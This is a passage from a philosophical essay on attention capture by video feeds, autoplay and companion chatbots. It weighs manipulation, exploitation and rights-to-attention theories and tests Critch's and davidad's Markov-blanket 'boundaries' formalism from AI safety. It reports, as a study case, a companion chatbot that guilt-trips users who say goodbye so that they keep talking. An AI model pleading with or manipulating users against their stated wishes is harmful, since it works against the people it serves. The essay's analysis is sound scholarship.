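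The argument also assumes that people have aims that a feed can work against. Kärki considers someone who follows a friend's example and revises their values until hours on the phone seem fine. That person's choices fit their values, yet Kärki thinks something has gone wrong, and leaves it partly to the community to determine what. A feed that shifts people's preferences could have the same result, and more individual control would offer them little once their preferences had changed. Yet Bombaerts, Anderson and colleagues, in *Attention as Practice*, observe that the dominant critique of persuasive technology appeals to individual autonomy and so seeks a remedy in more of this control. They welcome this critique but turn to Buddhist ethics for a different approach.

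### Manipulation in plain sight

Other philosophers see no need to treat taking attention as a separate wrong. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Those weaknesses can lie in emotions and habits as well as in gaps in knowledge, so manipulation doesn't require a false belief. Covertness matters because people can't weigh an influence they don't notice, and they may act on someone else's reasons while thinking the decision was their own.

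This fits the false story well, if somebody planted it, but it fits the feed only in part. Most viewers know that the app picks clips to keep them watching, but few know what it has inferred about them or why a particular clip came up when it did. Autoplay is hardly hidden, since the next clip starts in front of the viewer. Uber's app for drivers has had a similar feature that lines up the next ride before the current one ends. Drivers may feel hurried by it, but they can see what is happening, so on a strict reading neither feature is manipulative.

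The chatbot fits even less well, because its pleas for users to stay are not covert. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, some participants recognized what the companion was doing and stayed longer to tell it off.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can be entirely open. One example, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. The chatbot's goodbye is very nearly the same case.

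Klenk adds the example of a marketing expert who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that either the daughter could have resisted and gave in for a bad reason, or she couldn't have resisted and her father coerced her. Either way, she knew what was influencing her. But "coercion" seems too strong a word for a weekend of sighing, and saying she gave in for a bad reason leaves out her father's part in her decision.

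Another of Klenk's arguments doesn't depend on intuitions about fathers. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, even though the manipulator has done nothing different. The obvious remedy would then be to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. That would be an odd remedy for X's feed, because a user who read all the published code would understand the feed far better but still see the same posts.

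Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Engagement optimization comes very close to this. A company that ranks clips purely by predicted watch time will show whichever clip holds the viewer longer, whether it is excellent or merely hard to stop watching, and the viewer's reasons for staying make no difference to the choice. The same is true of a company that trains a companion chatbot only on whether people keep talking. The smoke alarm is not manipulative by this definition, because its makers want the noise to tell people that there is smoke, and an alarm that rang at random would be useless to them.

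The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children in this sense, and suspects that doing so is often permissible. A novelist who adds a cliffhanger only because cliffhangers work might also count as manipulative. Calling a feed manipulative in this sense therefore describes what its operator is doing but does not show that it is wrong.

Attention capture can also be criticized as exploitation, even when everyone can see it happening. The philosopher Allen Wood describes exploitation as using someone for your own ends by playing on a weakness. This can be harmless, as when a basketball player takes advantage of a defender's lapse, but it is wrong when it shows disrespect. Critics of addictive platforms argue that the disrespect takes an unusual form because users themselves supply the data that makes the product harder for them to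 resist. Cigarettes, by contrast, stay the same even if a smoker comes to crave them more.

These critics think recruiting people this way is worse than paternalism. A paternalist at least cares what is good for you, while a company that turns your own behaviour against you treats your interests as if they didn't count. They also argue that the benefits of social media can't excuse it, because people could keep in touch with their friends without infinite scroll.

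The full argument requires users to be addicted, and most people who watch for too long probably aren't. The point about data doesn't depend on addiction, but it is incomplete, because learning from people's behavior can also benefit them, as when a good librarian learns from what people borrow. A company uses data against its users only when it uses it to hold them for longer than suits them. To say when that happens, the critics have to refer to the users' own aims, as Williams and Kärki do.

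### When attention shapes belief

A more basic objection is that nobody can separate attention from belief, because what people attend to shapes what they come to believe and value. *The attention market* describes a trade in the ability to influence people's attention by changing their surroundings, and treats attention as central to experience, agency and the formation of beliefs. If that is right, the feed might seem to change beliefs as the false story does, though at a different speed.

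Sebastian Watzl's theory of attention helps in judging the objection. In *The Ethics of Attention*, he holds that to pay attention is to regulate a priority structure, an ordering of the parts of one's current mental life by priority. The blog post *Structures of the Mind* gives the example of someone who is thinking about attention, sees the words on the page and more dimly the colour of the window, hears music, wants another coffee and has a lingering worry. Attention puts all of these in order. The order depends partly on the person's own guidance and partly on salience, the pull that something exerts without the person's choosing it.

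This ordering matters a great deal. In a longer essay with the same title, Watzl collects evidence that attention affects what people perceive and remember, and which options they consider when choosing. In one famous experiment, many people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

Selective attention to true information can also produce false beliefs. Watzl discusses an employer with an unconscious prejudice who dwells on the strengths of applicants from one group and the weaknesses of applicants from another. Even if every line in the CVs is true, the employer may hire the wrong person. Someone whose feed shows them many reports of real burglaries may come to believe that burglary is much more common than it is.

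These examples establish a causal link between taking attention and changing beliefs, but the two can still be different wrongs. Burglars usually trespass in order to steal, yet trespass and theft are separate offences because each can happen without the other. Taking attention and changing beliefs can also happen separately. A viewer can sit through forty true and harmless clips without changing their beliefs, while the reader of the hospital story was glad to give it a minute but came away believing something false.

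Watzl's theory also suggests how capture can work without changing beliefs. A viewer on their thirtieth clip still believes that sleep matters, but that thought has so little priority that they never consider stopping. If someone asked whether they should be asleep, the viewer would say yes at once.

Some cases suggest that attending well is part of knowing something, not just a cause of it. Watzl describes a doctor who glances at an X-ray, misses a lump and concludes that the patient is healthy. The conclusion is true, but arguably the doctor doesn't know it, because a proper look at the lump would have given good reason for doubt. On this view, anyone who distracted the doctor would have damaged the doctor's knowledge just by taking attention.

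Attending to the right things may also be part of having good values. Watzl borrows an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, in which two people on the subway are both aware of a woman with a heavy shopping bag, but her discomfort stands out to only one of them. Blum thinks the other person has a defect of character, regardless of how either of them then acts. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024) argues that recommender systems, as companies now design them, are apt to interfere with people's ability to attend to what matters morally.

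The two wrongs overlap but aren't identical. Distracting the doctor damages knowledge because the doctor, unlike the viewer in bed, was trying to find something out. Blum's example, if anything, supports the intrusion view, because it describes a fault in someone's attention that a complete list of their beliefs might leave out.

Watzl leaves open whether attention ever matters apart from its results. The intrusion view doesn't depend on the answer. Even if attention is only a means, it is a means to sleep, work and friendship as well as to true beliefs, and a feed can damage the first three without changing beliefs. But Watzl's essays mostly concern how people ought to direct their own attention, while the dispute over feeds is about what others may do to it, so the intrusion view needs a further argument that the essays don't supply.

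### What separates the cases

Four features might explain why some of the five cases seem wrong and others don't.

| Case | Content | Means of holding attention | Fit with the person's aims | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | True | A noise nobody can sleep through | Very good | Hard until the smoke clears |
| Absorbing novel | Openly fiction | The story | Good, unless it runs past bedtime | Easy, especially between chapters |
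| Truthful feed | True | Clips chosen for this viewer, which start by themselves | Poor after the planned stopping time | Easy, but nothing prompts it |
| False news story | False | An ordinary report | Poor, since the reader wanted the facts | Easy |
| Pleading chatbot | Doubtful claims about its feelings | Guilt | Against a stated wish | Easy, but unpleasant |

Content explains what is wrong with the false story and perhaps part of what is wrong with the chatbot, but it can't explain what is wrong with the feed. Neither ease of leaving nor the means used is enough by itself to judge a case. The alarm is the least objectionable of the five, yet it is the hardest to get away from, and it works on a reflex, bypassing thought more thoroughly than any feed.

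Fit with the person's aims is a better criterion. It explains why the alarm is welcome, and why the same noise would be outrageous if a mattress shop set it off to make people look in the window. But it does not distinguish the feed from the novel on nights when the reader stays up too late. To distinguish them, we also have to consider how each responds to the person. The novelist could not have known when this reader meant to sleep. The feed adapts to whether each viewer stays, but not to whether staying suits them. When a user plainly tells the chatbot that they want to go, its next message works against that wish.

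The feed therefore falls somewhere between the novel and the chatbot, and its exact position depends partly on what its operator knows. A company can't respect a viewer's bedtime if it doesn't know it, although it could ask. If the viewer sets a thirty-minute limit and the app covers the reminder with a new clip, the company is acting against a wish the viewer has recorded. A company does much the same if it learns that its chatbot sends pleading messages to users who try to leave, and doesn't change this.

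## Attention in the formal model of boundaries

We can only say that a company is acting against people's wishes if we know what those wishes are. Critch hoped that boundaries could protect people without that knowledge. *Agent membranes and formalizing “safety”* quotes his aim "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences". His reason is that outsiders can often detect a boundary by measuring how information flows, but usually have to infer preferences from behaviour. In October 2022 Critch turned the idea into a mathematical model with an exact measure of how much influence gets past a boundary by the wrong route, and this measure is zero for the forty clips.

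### Markov blankets and infiltration

The model relies on mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If a friend watches the toss and reports it truthfully, the toss and the report share one bit. If the friend guesses without looking, they share none. For an event with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

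*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain either way.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of the world, so that someone who knows those variables learns nothing more about one part from the other. Suppose a forecaster's map shows rain, the radio announces rain, and a listener in a windowless room picks up an umbrella. The map and the umbrella share information, since umbrellas go with rainy maps. But anyone who already knows what the listener heard learns nothing more about the umbrella from the map, so the mutual information between map and umbrella, given the broadcast, is zero.

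Critch puts such a blanket around a living system. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a beginner's guide to his model, starts with a person and an environment that each influence their own next state, and then places a boundary between them. The full model divides the state of the world at each moment *t* into four parts:

- *V*, the interior or "viscera", which for a mind means its thoughts
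- *A*, the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls (actions)
- *P*, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls (perceptions)
- *E*, the environment, which is everything else

If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the interior only through *P*, and the interior affects the environment only through *A*. Critch calls this a directed Markov blanket because influence has one way in and another way out. Real boundaries leak, and he measures the leaks in each direction:

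infiltration = Agg Mut( (*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁) ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ )

exfiltration = Agg Mut( (*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁) ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ )

Mut is mutual information, the variables after the vertical bar are those already known, and Agg is some way of combining the values from all moments, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is therefore how much an observer who knows a person's current thoughts, actions and perceptions can still learn from the environment about that person's next thoughts and actions. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, and a mind-reading device would cause it.

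### Why a feed scores zero

When the second clip starts, the environment includes the operator's servers, the ranking scores and the autoplay setting. All of these reach the viewer as light and sound from the phone, which belong to *P*. Infiltration is zero because learning that autoplay is on wouldn't help an observer who already knows everything the viewer is seeing, hearing and thinking to predict what the viewer will do next. The viewer can respond only to what the phone shows and plays.

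Infiltration would still be zero if autoplay kept the viewer up until dawn, because any influence that arrives through the senses counts as zero, however large its effect. The false news story and the pleading chatbot therefore cause no infiltration either. An X-ray machine can cause it, because radiation can damage cells without the person perceiving anything. The feed also causes no exfiltration when it infers someone's mood from their scrolling, because scrolling is an action.

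This follows from what Critch set out to measure. It would be odd to call it a mistake, since a measure that counted every sight and sound as an invasion would be useless.

Attention doesn't fit neatly into the four parts, though. Looking at something is an action, but movement at the edge of a screen can draw a person's eyes before they decide to look. Critch would assign each feature of the boundary to *A* or *P* according to whether the interior or the environment controls it more. Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the features divide so cleanly and expected some to be controlled by both sides or by neither. The direction of a person's gaze seems to be one of these. Critch's two measures can only be applied once the division is settled, so they can't measure a shift in control of the gaze from the person to the screen, which is how one might describe attention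 capture.

### Davidad's test

*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* describes one use davidad has in mind for the model, an AI system that would minimise boundary violations among citizens. In a comment under a later version, *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality*, davidad calls the approach "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency", the hypothesis that a set of prohibitions people can understand would be enough to make a catastrophe very unlikely. Such a system would protect people only against what the prohibitions cover, so davidad has a practical reason to care about what the model leaves out. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad expects the approach to cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which grows inside the blanket.

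Davidad also uses a different test from Critch's. The ordinary model of a person is of someone who perceives, decides and acts. In davidad's sense, someone "pierces" a person's boundary by making this model predict what happens less accurately than a richer model that allows influences to cross the boundary directly. A noise loud enough to cause damage would count, as would some superstimuli, which are stimuli too extreme for the ordinary model to handle. This is why davidad answered "probably not" about distracting someone by speaking and only "maybe" about showing them an advertisement.

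Davidad also considers offering someone a bad trade, knowing that they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen. Davidad says this is "definitely not" a violation, because you are exploiting a tendency that you did not corrupt. By the same reasoning, it would presumably not be a violation for a feed to exploit an existing habit of watching one more clip, though it might be one to create the habit. Davidad also allows free gifts of food, provided the person has the usual amount of control over whether to accept. Autoplay reduces a viewer's control over whether to accept the next clip, but only by the effort it takes to stop it.

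The drawback of using prediction error as a test is that it depends on what is normal. Once millions of people scroll past their bedtime, a good model of ordinary behaviour will predict that they do, and the error disappears. Davidad accepts a similar result for someone whose house is encased in concrete. Walling them in probably pierces the boundary, because people can normally walk out, but more concrete around someone who is already a prisoner adds no violation. By the same reasoning, a new way of holding the attention of viewers who are already stuck to their phones might not count as a violation.

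Davidad, who describes existing advertising as "already pretty bad", has suggested extra safeguards against psychological harm. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Another commenter thought this probably wasn't a realistic option, since companies and countries already use such systems to compete, and mentioned TikTok. Davidad also suggested a criterion for deception, but this would not help someone watching a long series of truthful clips.

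Apart from these short answers, nobody seems to have analysed attention capture within the boundary model. Critch comes closest when he discusses whether people could still correct an AI system. In a passage in the compilation, he says that the system must not reduce their autonomy by "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera (thoughts)". On a broad reading, that includes their attention. This prohibition is much wider than a ban on infiltration, because an AI system can interfere with someone's perceptions continually without causing any infiltration.

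### Moving the boundary

Infiltration would still be zero if the model's boundary enclosed the phone as well as its owner. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that a mind has several nested boundaries, some of which include objects outside the person. Even if a phone can be part of its owner's mind, the feed would not be operating inside the boundary, because its clips would arrive through the phone's network connection, which would then be the passive boundary.

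Other critics doubt that a Markov blanket can pick out a person at all. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski presents an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a causal graph whose nodes are small regions of space and time, a blanket is a fixed set of nodes, but people move, and where they go depends on what they see. If someone might turn left or right at a junction, no fixed set of nodes contains that person and nothing else. One could avoid this problem by starting from a graph that already has a node for the person, but then one wouldn't need a blanket to find them.

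John Wentworth replied that a variable can be a quantity such as the temperature of the person's skin, wherever the skin is, and doesn't have to be a fixed place. Demski conceded that the argument had assumed too close a fit between blankets and causal graphs. But he pointed out that without the graph it is hard to say which variables are inputs and which are outputs, and Critch needs both. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) takes an approach similar to Wentworth's and identifies an object by the statistics of its boundary. A cell can then have the same kind of boundary from day to day while it exchanges matter with its surroundings.

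Researchers also disagree about whether Markov blankets exist in the world at all. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers use blankets to define living things, and the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and others have criticised them for treating a feature of a statistical model as a physical boundary. In his work on the attention economy, Bruineberg traces the urge to check a phone to the expectation of resolving some uncertainty, which is easy when there is always something new to look at. This helps explain why people pick up their phones, but someone checking for news of a sick relative has the same expectation.

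None of these arguments changes the result for feeds, because a better way of locating the person would still place the screen outside them, with their eyes in between.

### Adding a variable for attention

To register attention capture, a measure has to count influence that comes through the senses. The one below is a new construction, since nobody appears to have published a version for Critch's model. It needs three variables. *D* is the design, here whether autoplay is on or off. *M* is what the person meant to do when the clip ended, and *C* is whether they continue to attend. Then

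influence on attention = Mut( *D* ; *C* | *M* )

Unlike infiltration, this takes the person's intention as known and leaves their perceptions out, so an effect that arrives through the eyes still counts.

Suppose a viewer means to stop watching. They stay with probability 0.8 if autoplay is on and 0.3 if it is off. If each setting is equally likely, the overall probability of staying is 0.55.

- Uncertainty without knowing the setting: *H*(0.55) ≈ 0.993
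- Average uncertainty knowing the setting: (*H*(0.8) + *H*(0.3)) / 2 ≈ 0.802
- Influence on attention: 0.993 − 0.802 ≈ 0.19 bits

For a viewer who already meant to keep watching, autoplay might raise the chance of staying only from 0.9 to 0.95, an effect of less than 0.01 bits. Averaging over both kinds of viewer would hide much of the effect on those who wanted to leave, so it is better to report the two figures separately.

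The figure also depends on the equal odds. If 99% of viewers have autoplay on, the figure for those who mean to stop falls from 0.19 to about 0.008 bits, although autoplay affects each of them as much as before. If everyone has it on, the figure is zero, because autoplay no longer varies. Infiltration has the same weakness, since it too depends on which possible histories the modeller considers and how likely each is. A company could therefore reduce its measured influence to zero by giving everyone the same design. Setting *D* by experiment solves this problem, as the researchers did when they switched off autoplay for some Netflix viewers.

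Another remedy is to take the largest value that any mix of settings could produce. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, do this for a broader quantity, and theirs is probably the closest published relative of the measure above. They define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can influence its actions. At each step they ask how much the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what earlier actions reveal, and they add up the answers:

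Σ Mut( *O*₁, …, *O*ᵢ ; *A*ᵢ | *A*₁, …, *A*ᵢ₋₁ )

Here *O* stands for observations and *A* for actions, and plasticity is the maximum of this sum over a chosen set of environments. In the autoplay example, the sum is largest when the odds are very nearly equal, so the plasticity is still about 0.19 bits.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, meaning the environment's ability to influence the agent. In their example of two people playing poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Similarly, a viewer's susceptibility to a feed equals the feed's power over the viewer. But they suggest that something with no plasticity, which does the same thing whatever it observes, isn't an agent, and they don't treat plasticity as a harm.

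### Why the number of bits is not enough

The measure gives an awkward answer when applied to influences that people want.

| Influence | What it changes | Without it | With it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay, for a viewer who means to stop | Chance of staying | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| A time limit the same viewer has set | Chance of staying | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| A smoke alarm, for someone asleep | Chance of leaving | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

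The smoke alarm has more than three times as much influence as autoplay, and it may save the sleeper's life. The time limit exactly undoes the effect of autoplay but has the same mutual information, because mutual information measures how far an influence determines what someone does, regardless of the direction of the effect or whether it helps or hinders them.

Bits are also a poor guide to how much time people lose. If the viewer faces the same odds after every clip, they watch an average of 4 further clips with autoplay and 0.4 without it. In a feed with a much stronger pull, autoplay might raise the chance of staying from 0.9 to 0.975. This is about 0.02 bits per clip, a tenth of the earlier figure, but the average rises from 9 further clips to 39. Measuring bits over the whole session instead of per decision narrows the gap between the two feeds, but the figure for the second is still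 lower.

A measure of violation therefore needs a term for whether the person accepts the influence. The simplest is a number *e*, equal to 1 if they would endorse it on reflection and 0 if they wouldn't:

unendorsed influence = (1 − *e*) × Mut( *D* ; *C* | *M* )

The alarm and the time limit now score zero. Autoplay scores 0.19 for a viewer who resents it and zero for one who is glad of it, so the same feature can be a violation for one person and a convenience for another. Finding out *e* is a practical problem, and a feed that has changed what the viewer values might also have changed *e*.

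Critch's model includes something like consent, but it doesn't rule out attention capture. He imagines two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. He says the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it because it followed Bailey's decision rule. But a decision rule in his model only describes how a system behaves, and he stresses that a rule can fit the behavior well without the decisions being good. A viewer who always watches forty clips has a decision rule that leads to forty clips, so by that standard the feed didn't violate the viewer's boundary.

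Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, run into a similar difficulty outside the boundary model. They define attentional agency as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions, and measure it by comparing what a platform gives a user with the most it could give:

Pull = value the user gets / greatest value the platform could deliver

If the best possible feed would be worth 10 to a user and advertising reduces that to 8, Pull is 0.8. Push is the corresponding fraction for advertisers and others who want the user's attention. The platform infers what the user values largely from behaviour, so a feed without advertisements that ranks purely by predicted engagement could reach a perfect Pull of 1. The formula also gives no item a value below zero and leaves out whatever else the person could be doing, so by this measure another clip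 can never make anyone worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that preferences inferred from behaviour can diverge from well-being, such as in attentional addiction.

Davidad concluded from the example of the surgeon's patient that a theory of boundaries needs to account for consent. He hoped that Critch would supply "boundary protocols" for opening a boundary by agreement. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad calls Critch's full vision superior but does not yet see how to fill in the mathematical details.

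Adding *M* and *e* gives up most of what made boundaries attractive to Critch, because both are facts about a person's aims that nobody can infer from flows of information. Nothing in the final formula refers to a boundary. For bodies, the boundary is useful before anyone asks about consent, because an AI system can see that a knife is about to cut someone's skin, which gives it a reason to find out whether they agreed. Attention has no physical boundary like skin, but a design that keeps people watching after they meant to stop could also give the system a reason to find out whether they agreed.

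## Whether people have a right to their own attention

A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well, because patients have a right to decide who may cut into them. If people have a similar right over their attention, a company that takes it without their consent wrongs them even if no one can prove harm. Several philosophers and lawyers think people have such a right, but they derive it from different premises and so would judge the case of the person with the forty clips differently.

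### Arguments for a right

In *The Right to Attention* (2016), the legal scholar Tran argues that people are entitled to their attention because it is their property and part of their dignity. Tran derives a loose bundle of rights from this, including rights to refuse demands for attention, not to receive spam, and not to be made to take in information against one's will. The last right would count against American state laws that require women to have an ultrasound before an abortion.

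The premise that people own their attention is weak. Newman finds little support for it except that attention is valuable and becoming more so, and points out that clean air is also valuable but isn't private property. Dignity supports the right better but fits badly with ownership, because people can sell what they own, yet they often appeal to dignity to explain why something, such as a kidney, should not be for sale.

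Anuj Puri's *The Right to Attentional Privacy* (2021) bases the right on autonomy. Puri follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom a person has a right when one of their interests is important enough to put other people under a duty. Puri thinks the interest in controlling one's attention passes this test, and that two techniques threaten it. Hypernudges are prompts that software tailors to each user with data about them. Supernormal stimuli are exaggerated versions of things people evolved to respond to, as a milkshake is of ripe fruit. The right would require companies to limit their use of these techniques and governments to provide safeguards.

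The strength of Puri's argument depends on the evidence that these techniques overpower people. Puri comes close to calling them coercive, but the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski notes that there is little evidence either way about hypernudges, and that ordinary nudges have generally achieved less in the real world than in the laboratory. A red badge that makes someone slightly more likely to open an app has hardly taken away their autonomy.

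Chomanski's own argument doesn't depend on any particular technique. It works by analogy with the body:

1. People have a right to bodily integrity, meaning a right against significant interference with their bodies that they have not agreed to.
2. If they have that right, they also have a right to mental integrity.
3. If they have a right to mental integrity, they have a right to attention.
4. So people have a right to attention.

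The second step comes from the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg, who argue that whatever justifies a right over the body also justifies one over the mind. If people own themselves, they own their minds as well as their bodies. If the right is meant to let people control their own lives, brainwashing someone takes that control away just as pushing them onto a train track does. For the third step, Chomanski points out that much else in the mind depends on attention, including perception, memory and action, so a right that protected the mind but not attention would protect very little.

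The resulting right has two parts, a freedom to direct one's own attention and a claim against being distracted by others. Other considerations can outweigh it, so paramedics may disturb someone reading in a park. People can also waive it. A basketball player who takes a free throw before a booing crowd has no complaint, because withstanding the noise is part of the game.

The analogy between bodies and minds is weakest for ordinary contact. People can get through a day without touching a stranger, but hardly without affecting what strangers notice. That is why even a small needle prick violates a person's body if they haven't agreed to it, while the nearest mental equivalent, perhaps a shout in the street, usually violates nothing. So the word "significant" has to exclude far more effects on minds than on bodies, and we can't work out how many more from the analogy. Chomanski doubts that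 anyone can define the threshold satisfactorily, but lists signs that a distraction falls below it: it is brief, rare, harmless or easy to avoid, or the person doesn't much mind.

The third step also has a gap. The heart is central to the body, yet a good ghost story can make listeners' hearts beat faster without violating their bodily integrity. The importance of a capacity is a reason not to disable it, but a much weaker reason never to affect it. Schultz (2023), in *A Right To Attentional Freedom?*, uses an example of disabling from Kurt Vonnegut's "Harrison Bergeron", in which the law makes clever people wear a radio in one ear that plays a sharp noise every twenty seconds or so, and they can never finish a thought. The radio broadcasts no lies, and they may think whatever they like. If there is a right to mental integrity at all, it must forbid the radio, so taking attention can violate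 the right even when beliefs stay the same.

The forty clips are much further from the threshold. Each was short and easy to avoid, so judging them one at a time would never reveal a violation. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) criticises privacy law for judging encroachments separately, and argues that by ignoring small ones the law helps people get used to being watched. The threshold for attention should therefore apply to a whole session, or to months of them. This creates a difficulty, because a year of late nights may involve five different apps, none of which took a significant amount of attention by itself. Chomanski takes no position on whether platforms routinely violate the right.

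Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, accepts both parts of Chomanski's right and adds a right to strengthen one's capacity to attend. Fortney draws on Buddhist texts that describe the ordinary mind as "trembling" and "fickle", and as poorly controlled without training. If that is true, freedom from other people's distractions is worth less than it seems, since someone left in peace may still drift from one thought to the next. The fifth-century writer Buddhaghosa described what training requires, and warned against monasteries with too many chores, poor food or no good friends. Fortney concludes that people have a claim to support as well as to non-interference, and compares this with the right to education.

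That is a lot to ask on the basis of an interest, since people also have an interest in learning the piano. Fortney can reply that attention is different because people need it to pursue almost anything else, and schools already spend years teaching children to concentrate. The negative half of the right is easier to accept. If an app made people worse at concentrating in general, it would harm them beyond the time they lost to it. But Fortney relies on writers who report feeling more distracted than they used to, and doesn't claim to show that apps have this effect.

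### Protection that depends on the task

The law already protects attention in some situations. Kärki and the legal scholar Visa Kurki looked for examples, mostly in Finland, and found that the protection depends on what a person is doing. Students sitting an exam have what Kärki and Kurki call a concentration right. Other students must not make distracting noises such as constant loud sighing, though a single sigh is too minor to matter. The school must place its invigilators where they can move around without disturbing anyone. A student may walk across the room to hand in a paper but may not pace up and down, even if both are equally distracting.

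Someone writing in a busy café is free to concentrate but can't demand silence from the other tables. Drivers and lifeguards are in a different position because they have a duty to stay alert to whatever might happen. Finnish law forbids roadside signs that distract road users, and disturbing a driver in a way that endangers others can be a crime.

Kärki and Kurki don't think a complete right to govern one's own attention would be possible or desirable, since a loud noise can save a person from an approaching car. Their approach avoids much of the trouble with Chomanski's threshold, because the task determines how much distraction is too much. For example, a remark that is harmless on a train may be dangerous to a pilot landing a plane.

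It does less for the person with the forty clips. In these examples, the law restricts things that absorb attention, such as a film playing in front of a driver, when someone has a duty to stay alert, largely to protect other people. None of the examples protects people from neglecting their own plans because they are absorbed in something.

Caputo (2025) writes in *“Quiet” Enjoyment* that American courts have gone somewhat further. They once required physical harm to call something a nuisance to a neighbour. In the twentieth century they began to accept complaints about noises and smells that did no physical harm but made it hard for people to attend to what they wanted. Caputo argues that only an unstated right to attention can explain these decisions.

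One federal appeals court did recognise a right to one's own attention in 1951, when it ruled against radio broadcasts on Washington's streetcars and buses because forced listening destroys "freedom of attention". The Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year, treating the case as one about privacy and never mentioning attention. Nuisance cases might help someone kept awake by a neighbour's loudspeaker, but they are less useful against a phone that the person picked up, a point Newman makes about digital services in general.

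### Property, integrity and capacity

Economists call attention a scarce resource, and Caputo adds that it is only partly excludable, since people can't always keep others from taking it. Treating attention as a resource makes it easier to notice small losses that add up. Caputo cites research in which pupils in classrooms beside noisy railway tracks fell as much as a year behind in reading, though no single train can have set them back much. It also lets researchers put a price on attention.

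Attention is an unusual resource because nobody can store it or hand it over and leave. A person who sells an hour of attention has to be there for the hour, and what they miss in that time, such as a child's bedtime, may not happen again.

The theories of a right to one's own attention suggest three models of what that right gives a person, and each has different implications for free services that people get in exchange for their attention.

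| Model | What agreement does | What would wrong the user |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Sells attention at a price | Taking more than the user agreed to pay |
| Integrity | Gives permission, which the user can withdraw | Carrying on without permission, or obstructing withdrawal |
| Capacity | Leaves open whether the service does damage | Making the user less able to concentrate |

If attention is property, the operator of the feed owes the viewer for the nineteen and a half minutes beyond the thirty seconds they had planned. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their use, that is about 80 cents. A company could pay this every night and owe the viewer nothing more. This suggests that the property model is incomplete, because paying someone afterwards does not replace asking for their consent, just as a surgeon could not operate without asking and compensate the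 patient later.

Under the integrity model, money can be a person's reason for giving permission, but they can still take the permission back. Paying a boxer to fight, for example, doesn't give anyone a right to keep hitting a boxer who wants to stop. Similarly, the user of a free app doesn't owe the company a minimum amount of time, and the company must make it easy to leave.

The capacity model concerns lasting harm to a person's ability to concentrate. Philosophical Disquisitions distinguishes between protecting what people attend to and protecting their ability to concentrate deeply. An evening of silly clips may be a poor use of attention but leave that ability intact, while a stream of worthwhile messages could wear it down. On this model, even a user who is delighted with a service could have a complaint if it left them unable to read a book. Unlike the other two models, this one requires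 evidence of lasting damage. The integrity model best fits the example of the forty clips, and it makes the case depend on what the viewer agreed to.

### Consent to the next minute

Defenders of the exchange say that people use these services voluntarily because they expect to get more than they give up. Chomanski, who sets out this defence without endorsing it, cites an estimate by the economist William Rinehart that the average consumer values a year of Facebook at more than $4,500. The companies' annual revenue per user is at most around $200. People who think they give up too much attention can often buy a version without advertisements.

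The valuation is less reassuring than it looks, because people may demand a high price for quitting a service they wish didn't exist, as many students did with TikTok. Paying to remove advertisements also doesn't necessarily remove autoplay.

A service can also be worth having overall and still take more attention than its users agreed to give. Fortney imagines someone who accepts a few thirty-second advertisements every half hour in return for a free app. That exchange violates no right, but if the app also keeps showing outrageous posts that users brood over for far longer than they had planned, Fortney thinks it violates their right to be free from distraction.

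Campbell (2025) argues in *The Commodification of Attention* that to consent to something, a person has to attend to it and consider whether it fits their plans, which they can't do while something else has their full attention. This is a reason to doubt the defense that the person with the forty clips renewed their consent with each further minute because they could have closed the app at any time. By the thirtieth clip, the question of leaving didn't come up, so the viewer wasn't choosing to stay in any sense that would count as permission.

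Someone can consent in advance to time they never separately consider, provided they have a fair idea of what they are agreeing to. People watching a film don't keep asking themselves whether to leave, but nobody thinks the last hour happens without their consent, because they knew roughly how long the film was when they bought the ticket. Taken alone, Campbell's point would be an objection to the cinema too.

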